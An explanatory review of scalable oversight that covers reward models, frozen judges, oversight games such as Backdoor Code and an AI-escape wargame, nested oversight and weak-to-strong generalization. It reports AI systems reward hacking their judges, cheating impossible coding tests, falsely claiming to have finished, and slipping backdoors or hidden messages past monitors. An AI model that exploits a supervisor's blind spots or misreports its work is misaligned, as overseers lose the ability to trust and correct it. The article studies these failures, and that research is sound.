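# Can weaker models be trusted to supervise stronger ones? Reward models, judges and predictors in AI oversight

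## How one model supervises another

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a large language model, the score can come from a person, an automatic check such as comparison with the known answer to a maths problem, or another model. Developers increasingly use another model because people are slow and expensive and most tasks have no automatic check. The scoring model is often less capable than the model it scores. Whether such supervision can work is a central question in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors.

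Researchers call the model under training the *policy*. Its *supervisor* is whatever evaluates it: a person, a reward model, a judge or a predictor.

A *reward model* learns to score from human comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual recipe. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a model whose score r for each answer predicts those choices:

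P(annotators prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a single score means nothing by itself. When the scores are equal, A has a predicted 50% chance of winning, which rises to 88% when A leads by two points.

A *judge* is a language model prompted to evaluate an answer. It needs no comparison data of its own. Developers call it "frozen" if they leave it unchanged while the policy trains.

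A *predictor* forecasts what people would observe, for example on camera, if someone carried out a proposed action. People, or a search procedure, then choose actions whose forecasts look good. *Core assumptions of ELK* repeats the standard example, from a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center, in which a vault full of sensors and actuators guards a diamond. Some plan looks fine on camera but swaps the diamond for a fake. The predictor may contain information showing that the footage is misleading, and the problem of extracting that information is called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK).

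### The training loop

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used a frozen judge to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. At each step, the policy (the model being trained) wrote eight answers to each of eight problems. The judge read each problem and answer, without the reference solution, and was prompted to say whether the final answer was correct, yes or no. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no". The algorithm then compared each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, and made answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The runs lasted 150 to 250 steps.

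The judge's scores are this loop's only source of information about whether an answer is correct. If a wrong answer scores well, the update reinforces whatever produced it, just as it would for a right one. Many recipes therefore add a penalty for drift, which Wang left out. With the penalty, the policy maximises its average reward minus a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting model.

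### Why the supervisor is often the weaker party

The most obvious reason to use a small judge is to save compute, since a judge has to run on every answer the policy produces, sometimes more than once. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled their judge eight times per answer and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter judge could replace GPT-4o at no loss when the model under evaluation was strong or the problems were very easy or very hard, but neither judge helped much in those conditions.

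Timing is another reason a supervisor can be weaker than the model it supervises. When a company trains its next model, the best finished model it has is the previous one. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call this a natural way for development to proceed, and their set-up imitates it with a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. A frozen judge also falls behind during a training run as the policy improves.

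People will eventually be in the judge's position. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and no human reviewer can reliably tell whether it is safe to run. They therefore used weak models to stand in for people and strong models to stand in for the future systems. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because a small model's mistakes may differ in kind from a person's.

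### Three meanings of trust

A supervisor may deserve trust because it is accurate on ordinary outputs, because it stays accurate on outputs optimised against it, or because it is honest. A supervisor can have some of these properties without the others, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Benchmarks measure accuracy on ordinary outputs. For most subjects in RewardBench 2, a reward model or judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Accuracy always depends on which outputs are tested. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines it as agreement with the true ranking over a stated distribution of output pairs. A benchmark score can therefore mislead if the policy's answers are unlike those in the benchmark.

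A reward model's score can be treated as the answer's true quality plus an error. Over ordinary answers the errors may average out to zero, but training selects for high scores, and a large positive error can raise an answer's score as easily as real quality can. The policy being trained also starts to produce answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data. Liu and colleagues point out that good performance on the old distribution does not guarantee good performance on the new one.

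A reward model that scores well on a benchmark doesn't always train a good policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on choosing the best of 16 finished answers, and benchmark scores predicted the results well (a correlation of 0.87). When 17 reward models were used for reinforcement learning, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the top scorers did badly because they were built from a different base model than the policy. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained on a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward by exploiting the supervisor's errors instead of doing the task better.

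Honesty is separate from both kinds of accuracy. Burns and colleagues define it as reporting what one believes to be true, whether or not it is true. A weak judge can therefore be honest and wrong, and a capable one could accept an answer it recognises as wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe the common picture of oversight as a weaker but "trusted" judge facing a powerful but "untrusted" model, which leaves the judge's competence in doubt but not its honesty. Experiments with frozen judges mostly assume honesty too. That is a much bigger assumption to make about a predictor, which might forecast accurately only as long as accuracy served some goal of its own.

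### Counting the supervisor's errors

The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor accepts. It matters more than overall accuracy here because a policy can learn to produce the wrong answers that the supervisor accepts.

Take a policy that is right 60% of the time, and a judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Suppose training then leaves the policy's accuracy alone but teaches it a style of wrong answer that the judge accepts 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers:

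| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Right answers accepted | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 36 |
| All answers accepted | 56 | 84 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 86% | 57% |

In the example, acceptance climbs from 56% to 84%, so anyone who watched only the reward would conclude that the policy had improved a great deal. A more useful measure here is verifier gain, which Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the policy's accuracy. It falls from +26 percentage points to −3, which means that keeping only the answers the judge accepts helps at the start, but by the end a user would do slightly better to ignore the judge.

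When Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a judge twice its size, the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90% over 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. The same recipe raised the policy's accuracy by about five points when the reward came from the true answers, so the problem was the judge. Judges can accept even obvious errors. A still larger judge passed a solution that set out every step correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

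A judge's false positive rate also depends on the model it evaluates. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both judges and problem solvers and found that the better a model was at solving problems, the harder its mistakes were to catch. Using a larger judge does not reliably fix this. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, larger judges were more accurate overall, but their false positive rate often rose with size, for instance when DeepSeek models evaluated other DeepSeek models.

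The false positive rate also depends on how strict the judge is, since a judge that rejects everything has a rate of zero. The *AUC* (area under the curve) doesn't depend on strictness. It is the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang's judges started with AUCs between 0.68 and 0.89. An AUC measured before training still describes only ordinary outputs.

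### Measuring the capability gap

The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the policy and its supervisor. Researchers measure it in at least four ways: by parameter count, by how well each model solves the task, by how well each judges answers to the task, and by Elo, a rating from chess that turns wins and losses into points. The choice of measure can change which model counts as weaker.

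One of Wang's judges, Qwen3-0.6B, is much weaker than the policy it supervised when measured by size, with 0.39 times as many parameters. But its solving accuracy was nearly the same, at 58.5% against the policy's 61%. It also judged this policy's answers slightly better than a judge as large as the policy did, with an AUC of 0.70 against 0.68. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy was larger than the judge throughout, but it began with a slightly lower solving accuracy than the judge's 66% or so and soon overtook it.

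Solving a task and judging a solution are different skills, though they tend to go together. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested small models on tasks in a computer terminal. With repeated attempts, the small models came closer to frontier models at producing at least one success, but they remained much worse at telling which attempt had succeeded. Choosing among 32 attempts on one benchmark, a 9-billion-parameter model picked a successful one 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a random pick. This gain was only 28% of the maximum possible improvement over random picking.

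Parameter count alone does not determine how well a model judges. Specialised training can make up for small size. In Malik and colleagues' results, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 84.1 overall, ahead of two frontier models of the time that served as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5), although Gemini beat it on the maths questions by 89.8 to 77.6. The method used to get a verdict from a model also matters. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ways of getting yes-or-no verdicts from the same models. On a set of science questions, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, beat asking the model for its verdict at every size tested. The models contained information that asking did not reliably bring out.

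Elo ratings are easy to interpret, since a lead of 400 points implies ten wins in eleven games. But a general rating is a poor guide to how well a particular kind of oversight will work. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play games in which one side tries to get something past the other, and fitted separate ratings for each game and role. They then considered a supervisor whose general rating is 400 points lower than that of the model it oversees, with intermediate models allowed to bridge the gap in steps. They estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 10% of the time when the task was to spot a backdoor hidden in code.

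### Testing a weak supervisor where the answer is known

Researchers can't tell how well a supervisor did if nobody can check the policy's work. *Sandwiching* avoids this problem by using tasks that experts can check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned an earlier proposal for sandwiching into a full protocol. The model's ability lies between that of non-experts, who cannot do the task reliably, and experts, who can. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help. When they believe they have succeeded, the experts check the result, and researchers revise the method and repeat the process. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt without experts, as it would have to for systems more capable than any expert.

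In a first trial, participants answered hard exam questions and questions about long stories they had no time to finish, with help from a fallible chatbot. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot on an exam question were less likely to get it right. They suggest that some of the gain came from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot when they did not. A supervisor who knows things the model doesn't is useful, but this help shrinks as models learn more, and it doesn't show that the supervisor can catch the model's mistakes.

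Sandwiching also works with models in every role. Kenton and colleagues used maths problems with known answers. They kept the answers out of training and used them only to measure what the judge missed. Where no answer key exists, a stronger judge can replace it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps. The sign of reward hacking is a gap between their scores that widens during training. The size of the gap alone is weak evidence, because the stronger judge has biases too.

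Results from such tests often come as *performance gap recovered*, a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced:

performance gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The strong model was scored on how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on true answers. It would score 0 if it only matched its supervisor and 1 if it did as well as the model trained on true answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap.

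The share of the gap recovered depends heavily on the baseline. Kenton and colleagues report that debate, in which a critic argues against the policy's answer before the judge decides, recovered 45% of the gap. Their baseline was the best accuracy the policy reached with the judge alone, 72.6%. Debate reached 74.7% and training on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate gained two percentage points over the baseline. If the baseline were the judge's own solving accuracy of 66.7%, as Burns and colleagues would have measured it, debate would have recovered 76% of the gap and training with the judge alone 56%.

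## The case that a supervisor must keep up with the policy

A weak supervisor that closes half of a gap on problems with known answers may still fail when the gap widens and nobody knows the answers. Several alignment researchers expect it to fail because a supervisor can only reward what it can recognise. The argument predates language-model judges, and its original form assumes a supervisor more capable than the policy it supervises.

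### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this as the *informed oversight* problem, and *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) formalizes it. Policy A produces an output y with true value U(y). Supervisor B's goal is for U(y) to be high, but B cannot observe it, so B gives A a reward B(y), B's estimate of U(y).

This works only if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate relative to A, meaning that A could not make a better one. B can be wrong about many outputs without doing harm, as long as A cannot identify which ones. Once A can identify them, the easiest way for it to earn reward is to produce outputs that B overrates.

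B can fail this test even when B is smarter than A. Suppose a Sudoku puzzle has many solutions, and B wants A to fill in some of the cells in a way that can be extended to a full solution. A solves the whole puzzle and hands over some of the cells, so A knows they fit a solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions B finds don't match A's cells, so B can't tell whether those cells fit a solution or lead to a dead end.

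A second example uses a one-way function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a string from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Suppose a string is valuable if it comes from an input beginning with 111. A picks such an input and computes the string, while B sees only the string. Being smarter hardly helps B tell whether the string is valuable, because A's only advantage is having chosen the input.

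In both cases A could simply show its work, as a comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same text, points out. B could then pay A for handing over the full grid or the original input. But now suppose B wants pictures of cats with no secret message hidden in the pixels. Someone who knows of a hidden message can prove it is there, but no short proof shows that a picture has none. B has to give all cat pictures the same score, and A earns nothing extra for a clean one. Backdoors in software have much the same structure. B needs the arguments against an output, and A has no reason to volunteer them. (Debate pays a second model to find them.)

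One proposed remedy is to let B see A's thought process as well as its output. A smarter B that understood how A works could then use everything A used, so its estimate would be as good as A's. A weaker B may see every step and still not understand why A took it. It also lacks some of A's general knowledge, as well as whatever A worked out while producing this output.

A weak supervisor will also have trouble finding its own weaknesses. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a simple version of this. If two outputs look identical to a judge when it sees them separately, the judge must give the same report on both, including its stated confidence. It can learn about this blind spot only from someone who can tell the two outputs apart, so developers can't find the blind spot just by asking the judge. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't cover outputs shown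 side by side, where the judge might notice a difference.

### Why the problem should grow with the gap

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) assumes, rather than shows, that as a policy gets more capable, a fixed evaluator covers no more of an output's quality, and possibly less. Its reason is that stronger policies produce more complicated outputs, with longer chains of tool use and more intricate reasoning. This can happen even if the policy hides nothing, though deliberate hiding would make it worse. The assumption is false for some tasks. For example, comparing a final answer with an answer key is no harder when a stronger model wrote the answer. The assumption is much more plausible for research or large software projects.

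When people can read a transcript and see that something is wrong, they can change the training and look again. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that this process needs ground truth, which supervisors can't reliably get for a system smarter than they are. The system's actions may be too complex to understand and its mistakes too subtle to catch.

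Hubinger did not think that the models of late 2025 had reached that point. Reviewers sometimes needed help from other models, but only because there was so much to read. The alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that alignment was still on "easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. On this view, the success of supervision so far is weak evidence that it will keep working. That also means we can't learn much from past experience about whether the view is right.

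In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk Noam Brown gave on Stephen McAleer's behalf, McAleer argues that reasoning models will eventually outsmart the small, trusted models that monitor them. He concludes that developers should spend a lot of compute on the supervisor as well, for instance by training it against a generator that searches for ways to fool it. This kind of training needs tasks with known answers, so that developers can tell when the supervisor has been fooled, and the resulting skill may not transfer to tasks without them. Brown disagreed during the talk and said that a weaker monitor might cope because monitoring is the easier task. If so, whether a given monitor can cope depends on how much easier monitoring is and how large the gap between the two models is.

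### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels and colleagues tried to measure this with their oversight games. They call the supervisor the *Guard* and its opponent, usually the more capable model, the *Houdini*. If the two have Elo ratings G and H in a game, the chance that the Guard wins is

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

As with a reward model's scores, only the difference between the two ratings matters. The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when it trails by 400 points.

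The next step is to relate a model's rating in a game to its general ability, g. For g they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. They proposed a line with a flat stretch at each end:

- rating = E₁ when g is at or below g₁
- rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- rating = E₂ when g is at or above g₂

The slope α is (E₂ − E₁)/(g₂ − g₁), the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. Below g₁, a model is too weak to play properly. Above g₂, its performance plateaus because it already plays as well as possible, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. If oversight of a task has such an upper plateau and both the policy and the supervisor have reached it, a stronger policy gains no advantage, so the supervisor no longer has to keep up.

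Engels and colleagues checked the shape with a counting game from the Nim family. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying the next one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Models wrote programs that played against each other. The programs' ratings showed all three stretches, levelling off once models had found the winning strategy. The fit was worse among the weaker models, perhaps because Arena ratings partly measure what people like. The results are decent evidence for the shape in a game with a known perfect strategy. The forecasts for the oversight games assume that neither side has reached a plateau.

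There were four oversight games:

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must vote out one secret killer | Helps both sides, but the Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose between two opposing answers after three rounds of argument | Helps the Guard, with little effect on the Houdini | 51.7% |
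| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the Houdini hid in a program | Helps the Houdini much more than the Guard | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company in five simulated months | Helps the Guard, with little effect on the Houdini | 9.4% |

Three of the four estimates are very low, even though they allow for intermediate models and use the number of steps that gives the best result. The fourth, for Debate, is higher, but a judge guessing at random would get 50%. In their summary, Engels and colleagues report that success falls to nearly zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, although in Debate guessing keeps it near 50%.

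These estimates are rougher than they look because they come from extending the fitted lines past the data. The models had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two of them were 400 points apart.

Backdoor Code seems to be the worst game for a supervisor that falls behind, since the Houdini's line is steep and the Guard's is nearly flat. To win, a Houdini had to alter a correct Python program so that it still passed its tests but failed on an input the Houdini chose, and the Guard had to miss the change. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. So the steep line mostly measures coding skill, and it should flatten once models can write a working backdoor nearly every time, which the 10% estimate doesn't allow for.

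Debate and Wargames also complicate the case. If the Houdini's line is flat, meaning that extra ability doesn't improve its play, the formula predicts that a Guard has the same chance against a strong opponent as against a weak one. A poor Guard would lose to either. The results therefore support only the narrower claim that the supervisor must keep up on tasks where extra ability makes the policy better at getting things past it. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight where the Guard starts with an advantage and benefits more than the Houdini as both improve.

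### Climbing in small steps

*Nested oversight* is meant to avoid large gaps in capability by having a trusted model supervise one slightly stronger than itself. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and supervises the next. People would have to supervise only the first model directly.

Burns and colleagues tried something similar with chess puzzles. They trained each model on labels from the next smaller one, with two intermediate sizes between the weak model and the final student. Accuracy kept rising as the gap between the weak model and the student grew, whereas it stopped improving when the weak model taught the student directly. They still concluded that this simple version would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using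 scalable oversight protocols in production.

An illustrative case shows why small steps help, and why they stop helping. Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first supervisor in general ability. Suppose also that the task favours supervisors, so that a supervisor has a 400-point lead in the game over a policy of equal general ability. Each point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides, and oversight must succeed at every step. With n equal steps, the formula from Engels and colleagues becomes

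P(success at every step) = [1 / (1 + 10^((800/n − 400)/400))]ⁿ

| Steps | General gap at each step | Supervisor's lead in the game | Success at one step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 27% |
| 16 | 50 | 350 | 88% | 13% |

Going from one step to four makes each contest much easier for the supervisor and raises overall success from 9% to 33%. Beyond that, the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier contests. The supervisor's lead can never exceed 400 points, however small the step, so its chance of success at each step stays below 91%, and at least one failure is likely over sixteen steps.

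The supervisor's starting advantage matters more than the number of steps. If the supervisor's lead at equal ability were 800 points instead of 400, oversight in four or five steps would succeed about 88% of the time. With no lead, a single step would be best, and it would succeed only 1% of the time. Nested oversight can therefore extend an existing advantage across a larger gap, but it can't create one. Even 88% is very low by the standards of other dangerous technologies. The US requires aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours, and Engels and colleagues cite this standard as a reason to quantify oversight failures.

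### Do the steps fail independently?

Multiplying the chances together assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other in ways that compound or reduce errors. When every step must succeed, a tendency for steps to succeed or fail together raises the chance of overall success. If the four steps in the example always succeeded or failed together, the whole climb would succeed 76% of the time instead of 33%.

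Using several checks on the same model helps less when the checks make the same errors. Two checks that each miss 20% of dangerous models will together miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if their errors are identical. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a chain in which each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next one is safe. Agents with the same weights, training data and methods will tend to make the same mistakes, so many agreeing results may provide much less evidence than they seem to. The developers could then be confident in a safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if every individual result is correct within its stated uncertainty.

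In most fields, later work would expose the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because a developer may trust an overoptimistic assessment and deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. In the nested scheme, that model would also become the next supervisor.

### Are the intermediate models honest?

The games don't really support nested oversight's assumption that a model that has passed supervision is trustworthy. When a Guard spots a backdoor, it stops that backdoor, but the model that wrote it is no more honest than before and no better suited to supervise the next model. Training would also have to make the model honest, and the win rates don't measure whether it does.

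An intermediate model can also be unreliable without intending sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues expect serious errors even in that case, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. They report that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Many such errors are easy to catch today, but they would be much harder to catch in research where nobody agrees on what a correct result looks like.

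*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined where strong models make errors under weak supervision. Weak models taught stronger ones to prefer harmless answers, while a second objective conflicted with that goal. The paper measured how many of the examples that a strong model got right without the conflict, but wrong with it, were in areas that the strong model knew and the weak one did not. It judged knowledge by each model's confidence after training on true labels. In the first set of experiments, the share was around 20% or more, and it exceeded half for some strong models taught by the smallest weak model. The share grew as the gap between the two models widened.

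Yang and colleagues call this deception, but the word is too strong for their experiment, which measures where the errors are, not why the model makes them. A weak teacher's labels are least certain and least accurate on the examples it doesn't know, so a competing objective should override them there first, even if the student has no intent to deceive. A wider gap between teacher and student also enlarges the set of examples that only the student knows, though in the case they plotted, the share of errors in that set grew faster than the set itself. Whatever the cause, this is a problem for weak supervisors because many of the new errors are where the supervisor is least able to see them.

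Using an intermediate model reduced the problem in these experiments, as expected under nested oversight, but only partly. Keeping only the teacher's correct, high-confidence labels did not help. The models were small and old, ranging from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B in the main experiments, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current systems.

### Do game ratings carry over to training?

Engels and colleagues prompted their Houdinis to be adversarial but did not train them against the Guards. A policy in training gives the same supervisor thousands of answers, and each update reinforces whatever scored well. A judge that wins 90% of separate games could lose badly to a policy that learns to produce the kinds of answers that beat it in the other 10%. In this respect, the game results probably overstate how well a supervisor would do against a policy in training.

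They may be too pessimistic in other ways. A policy in training may not be trying to fool anyone, and it can exploit only the errors it happens to come across. Developers can also update the supervisor when they notice a problem. Most importantly, a reward that is wrong on some answers can still improve the policy if it favours better answers on average, whereas a Guard loses the game if it misses one escape.

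Engels and colleagues name reinforcement learning from human feedback as a more realistic setting for testing their framework. For testing whether a supervisor must keep up with the policy, experiments that train the policy against a judge are more direct than any rating. Even a weak supervisor could teach a much stronger policy if the supervisor's errors are mostly random and hard for the policy to find.

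## The case that a weaker supervisor can be enough

People who expect weak supervision to work usually give one of three reasons. Judging an answer may be much easier than producing it. A strong model may learn the intended task from a weak teacher without also learning the teacher's mistakes. And a supervisor may help even when it can't tell whether an answer is right. Any of these could be true even if the others are false.

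### When judging is easier than producing

Leike (2024) points out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most proposals for scalable oversight assume evaluation is easier than generation. If evaluation is easier, people can supervise a system somewhat better at a task than they are, and an AI assistant that helps them evaluate has an easier job than the system it evaluates.

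A weaker supervisor is clearly enough for some tasks. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check. A proof in a formal language such as Lean may take great skill to find, while a simple program can check every step. In such cases the checker can be far weaker than the policy, because the answer contains everything needed to check it. Even so, a proof checker can't verify that the formal statement matches the question someone meant to ask, and tests of a program cover only the inputs someone thought to include.

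A judge can also check a worked solution step by step, and each step is easier than the whole problem. But the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. Suppose a judge is right about each step 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will catch a solution with one bad step at least 99% of the time, but it will also reject 63% of flawless 100-step solutions. If developers make the judge more lenient so that it accepts more good solutions, it will also accept more bad ones.

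The advantage disappears when the policy gives only a final answer. A judge that sees only "204" as the answer to a competition problem has to solve the problem to know whether 204 is right. The advantage also shrinks when the judge must confirm that something is absent, such as a backdoor.

A weak judge may check work badly even where checking is easy in principle. Wang's judge accepted a wrong sum, and the small models in *Blind Spots* often failed to pick out a successful attempt.

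Results with people are mixed too. Leike describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained critic models to point out bugs that people had inserted into code. The trained critics missed far fewer of these bugs than ChatGPT. With a critic's help, people were slightly better on average at judging whether programs were correct, but the difference could have been noise, even though confirming a bug that a critic has found should be much easier than finding it.

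Training can also make answers harder to judge. In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model to solve school-level maths problems and gave people 45 seconds to check each solution. When the model was rewarded only for correctness, people checked its solutions less accurately as training went on. They became more accurate when the model also had to convince a small verifier model. The verifier was learning to tell that model's solutions from those of another model trained to make wrong answers look correct. But the model trained to convince the verifier solved noticeably fewer problems than it could have.

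Leike also claims that evaluation is easier than generation for alignment research in particular. This claim is much harder to support because alignment research often has no ground truth, as Leike acknowledges, and it is the field where Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss the most serious errors.

### Learning from an imperfect teacher

Second, the supervisor may not need to judge well, because a pretrained model may already represent a task so well that the supervisor only has to indicate which task is wanted. Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times more compute than the smallest. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, then fine-tuned a larger one on the small model's labels for new examples.

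| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, each with two possible labels | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to be confident, even against its teacher, raised recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles, choosing the best first move | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% at some small gaps | Teaching through models of intermediate size |
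| Reward modelling, predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on ChatGPT conversations without the ratings, which improved recovery by about 10–20% |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language datasets but less in chess. Supervising very strong models with weak ones would require the pattern seen on the language datasets.

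Reward modelling matters most here, because reward models are themselves supervisors, but it had the worst results. With a recovery of 10%, the large reward model was barely more accurate than the small one whose labels it was trained on. Developers who trained a large reward model this way would get a supervisor almost as weak as the small one, at much greater cost. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not naturally represent which of two answers people would prefer, which would leave less existing knowledge for training on weak labels to draw out.

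Leike, who worked on the study, took this as some evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback will not scale. Once models are stronger than the people teaching them, training on human preferences may leave the models well short of what they could do. Leike said this was an argument by analogy, and added that in 2024 people could still usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

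### Copying the teacher's mistakes

The main risk is that the student learns to predict its teacher instead of doing the task. How likely that is depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose a teacher mislabels 20% of comparisons at random. Most labels are still right for any kind of question, so a student with enough examples can learn the correct pattern. But suppose the teacher always prefers the longer answer, which is the wrong choice 20% of the time. The student can match every label by learning to prefer length, and more data only reinforces that preference. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues expect a student given plain training to imitate its teacher perfectly and therefore perform no better.

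The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. On reward modelling, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on reward modelling and about 15 more on the language tasks. But finding the peak required true labels, which a real weak supervisor would not have.

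Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, so this particular problem shrank as the gap between teacher and student widened. That result may not hold when people are the teachers. The strong models in the experiment had never trained specifically to predict what small models would say, whereas future models will have learned from huge amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a human supervisor will say.

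Theoretical work gives some support to this picture. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple image-processing network that teaches a slightly more complex one. When data were plentiful, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but training for too long could undo some of the benefit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) finds that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it approximates the teacher's "posterior mean", which is roughly the average prediction of all the teachers that the same process might have produced. Averaging removes one teacher's quirks but not the mistakes that all such teachers share. The analysis also suggests that students do better when they make more confident predictions, which fits the finding that encouraging confidence helped on the language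 tasks.

### Newer results on preferences

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether reward models trained by weak teachers still work on preference data from a different source. They used two teacher-student pairs, each with a student of 8 billion parameters and a teacher of 1 to 1.7 billion. Each student trained on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and was then tested on two others of the same type. The results varied a lot. For example, one Llama student beat its teacher by 1.7 percentage points on its training dataset, but by 5.8 and 0.6 points on the other two.

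Le and colleagues' results look better for weak supervision than their emphasis on the fragility of the gains suggests. Even with plain training on weak labels, students beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets. On average these students fell 6.4 points short of the strong model's ceiling, but weak labels accounted for only about 1.15 points of that. The rest remained when the strong model trained on true labels, so most of the shortfall came from the change of dataset, which would also hurt a reward model trained by perfect supervisors. A penalty that kept the student's internal representations close to those of the original model cut the part due to weak labels to 0.23 points.

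These experiments also show that the share of the gap recovered can be misleading when the gap is tiny. In one setting, the ceiling was about a quarter of a point above the teacher, so a gain of less than half a point counted as recovering 173% of the gap.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a much more impressive figure. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap at best. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then searched in parallel for better methods and recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

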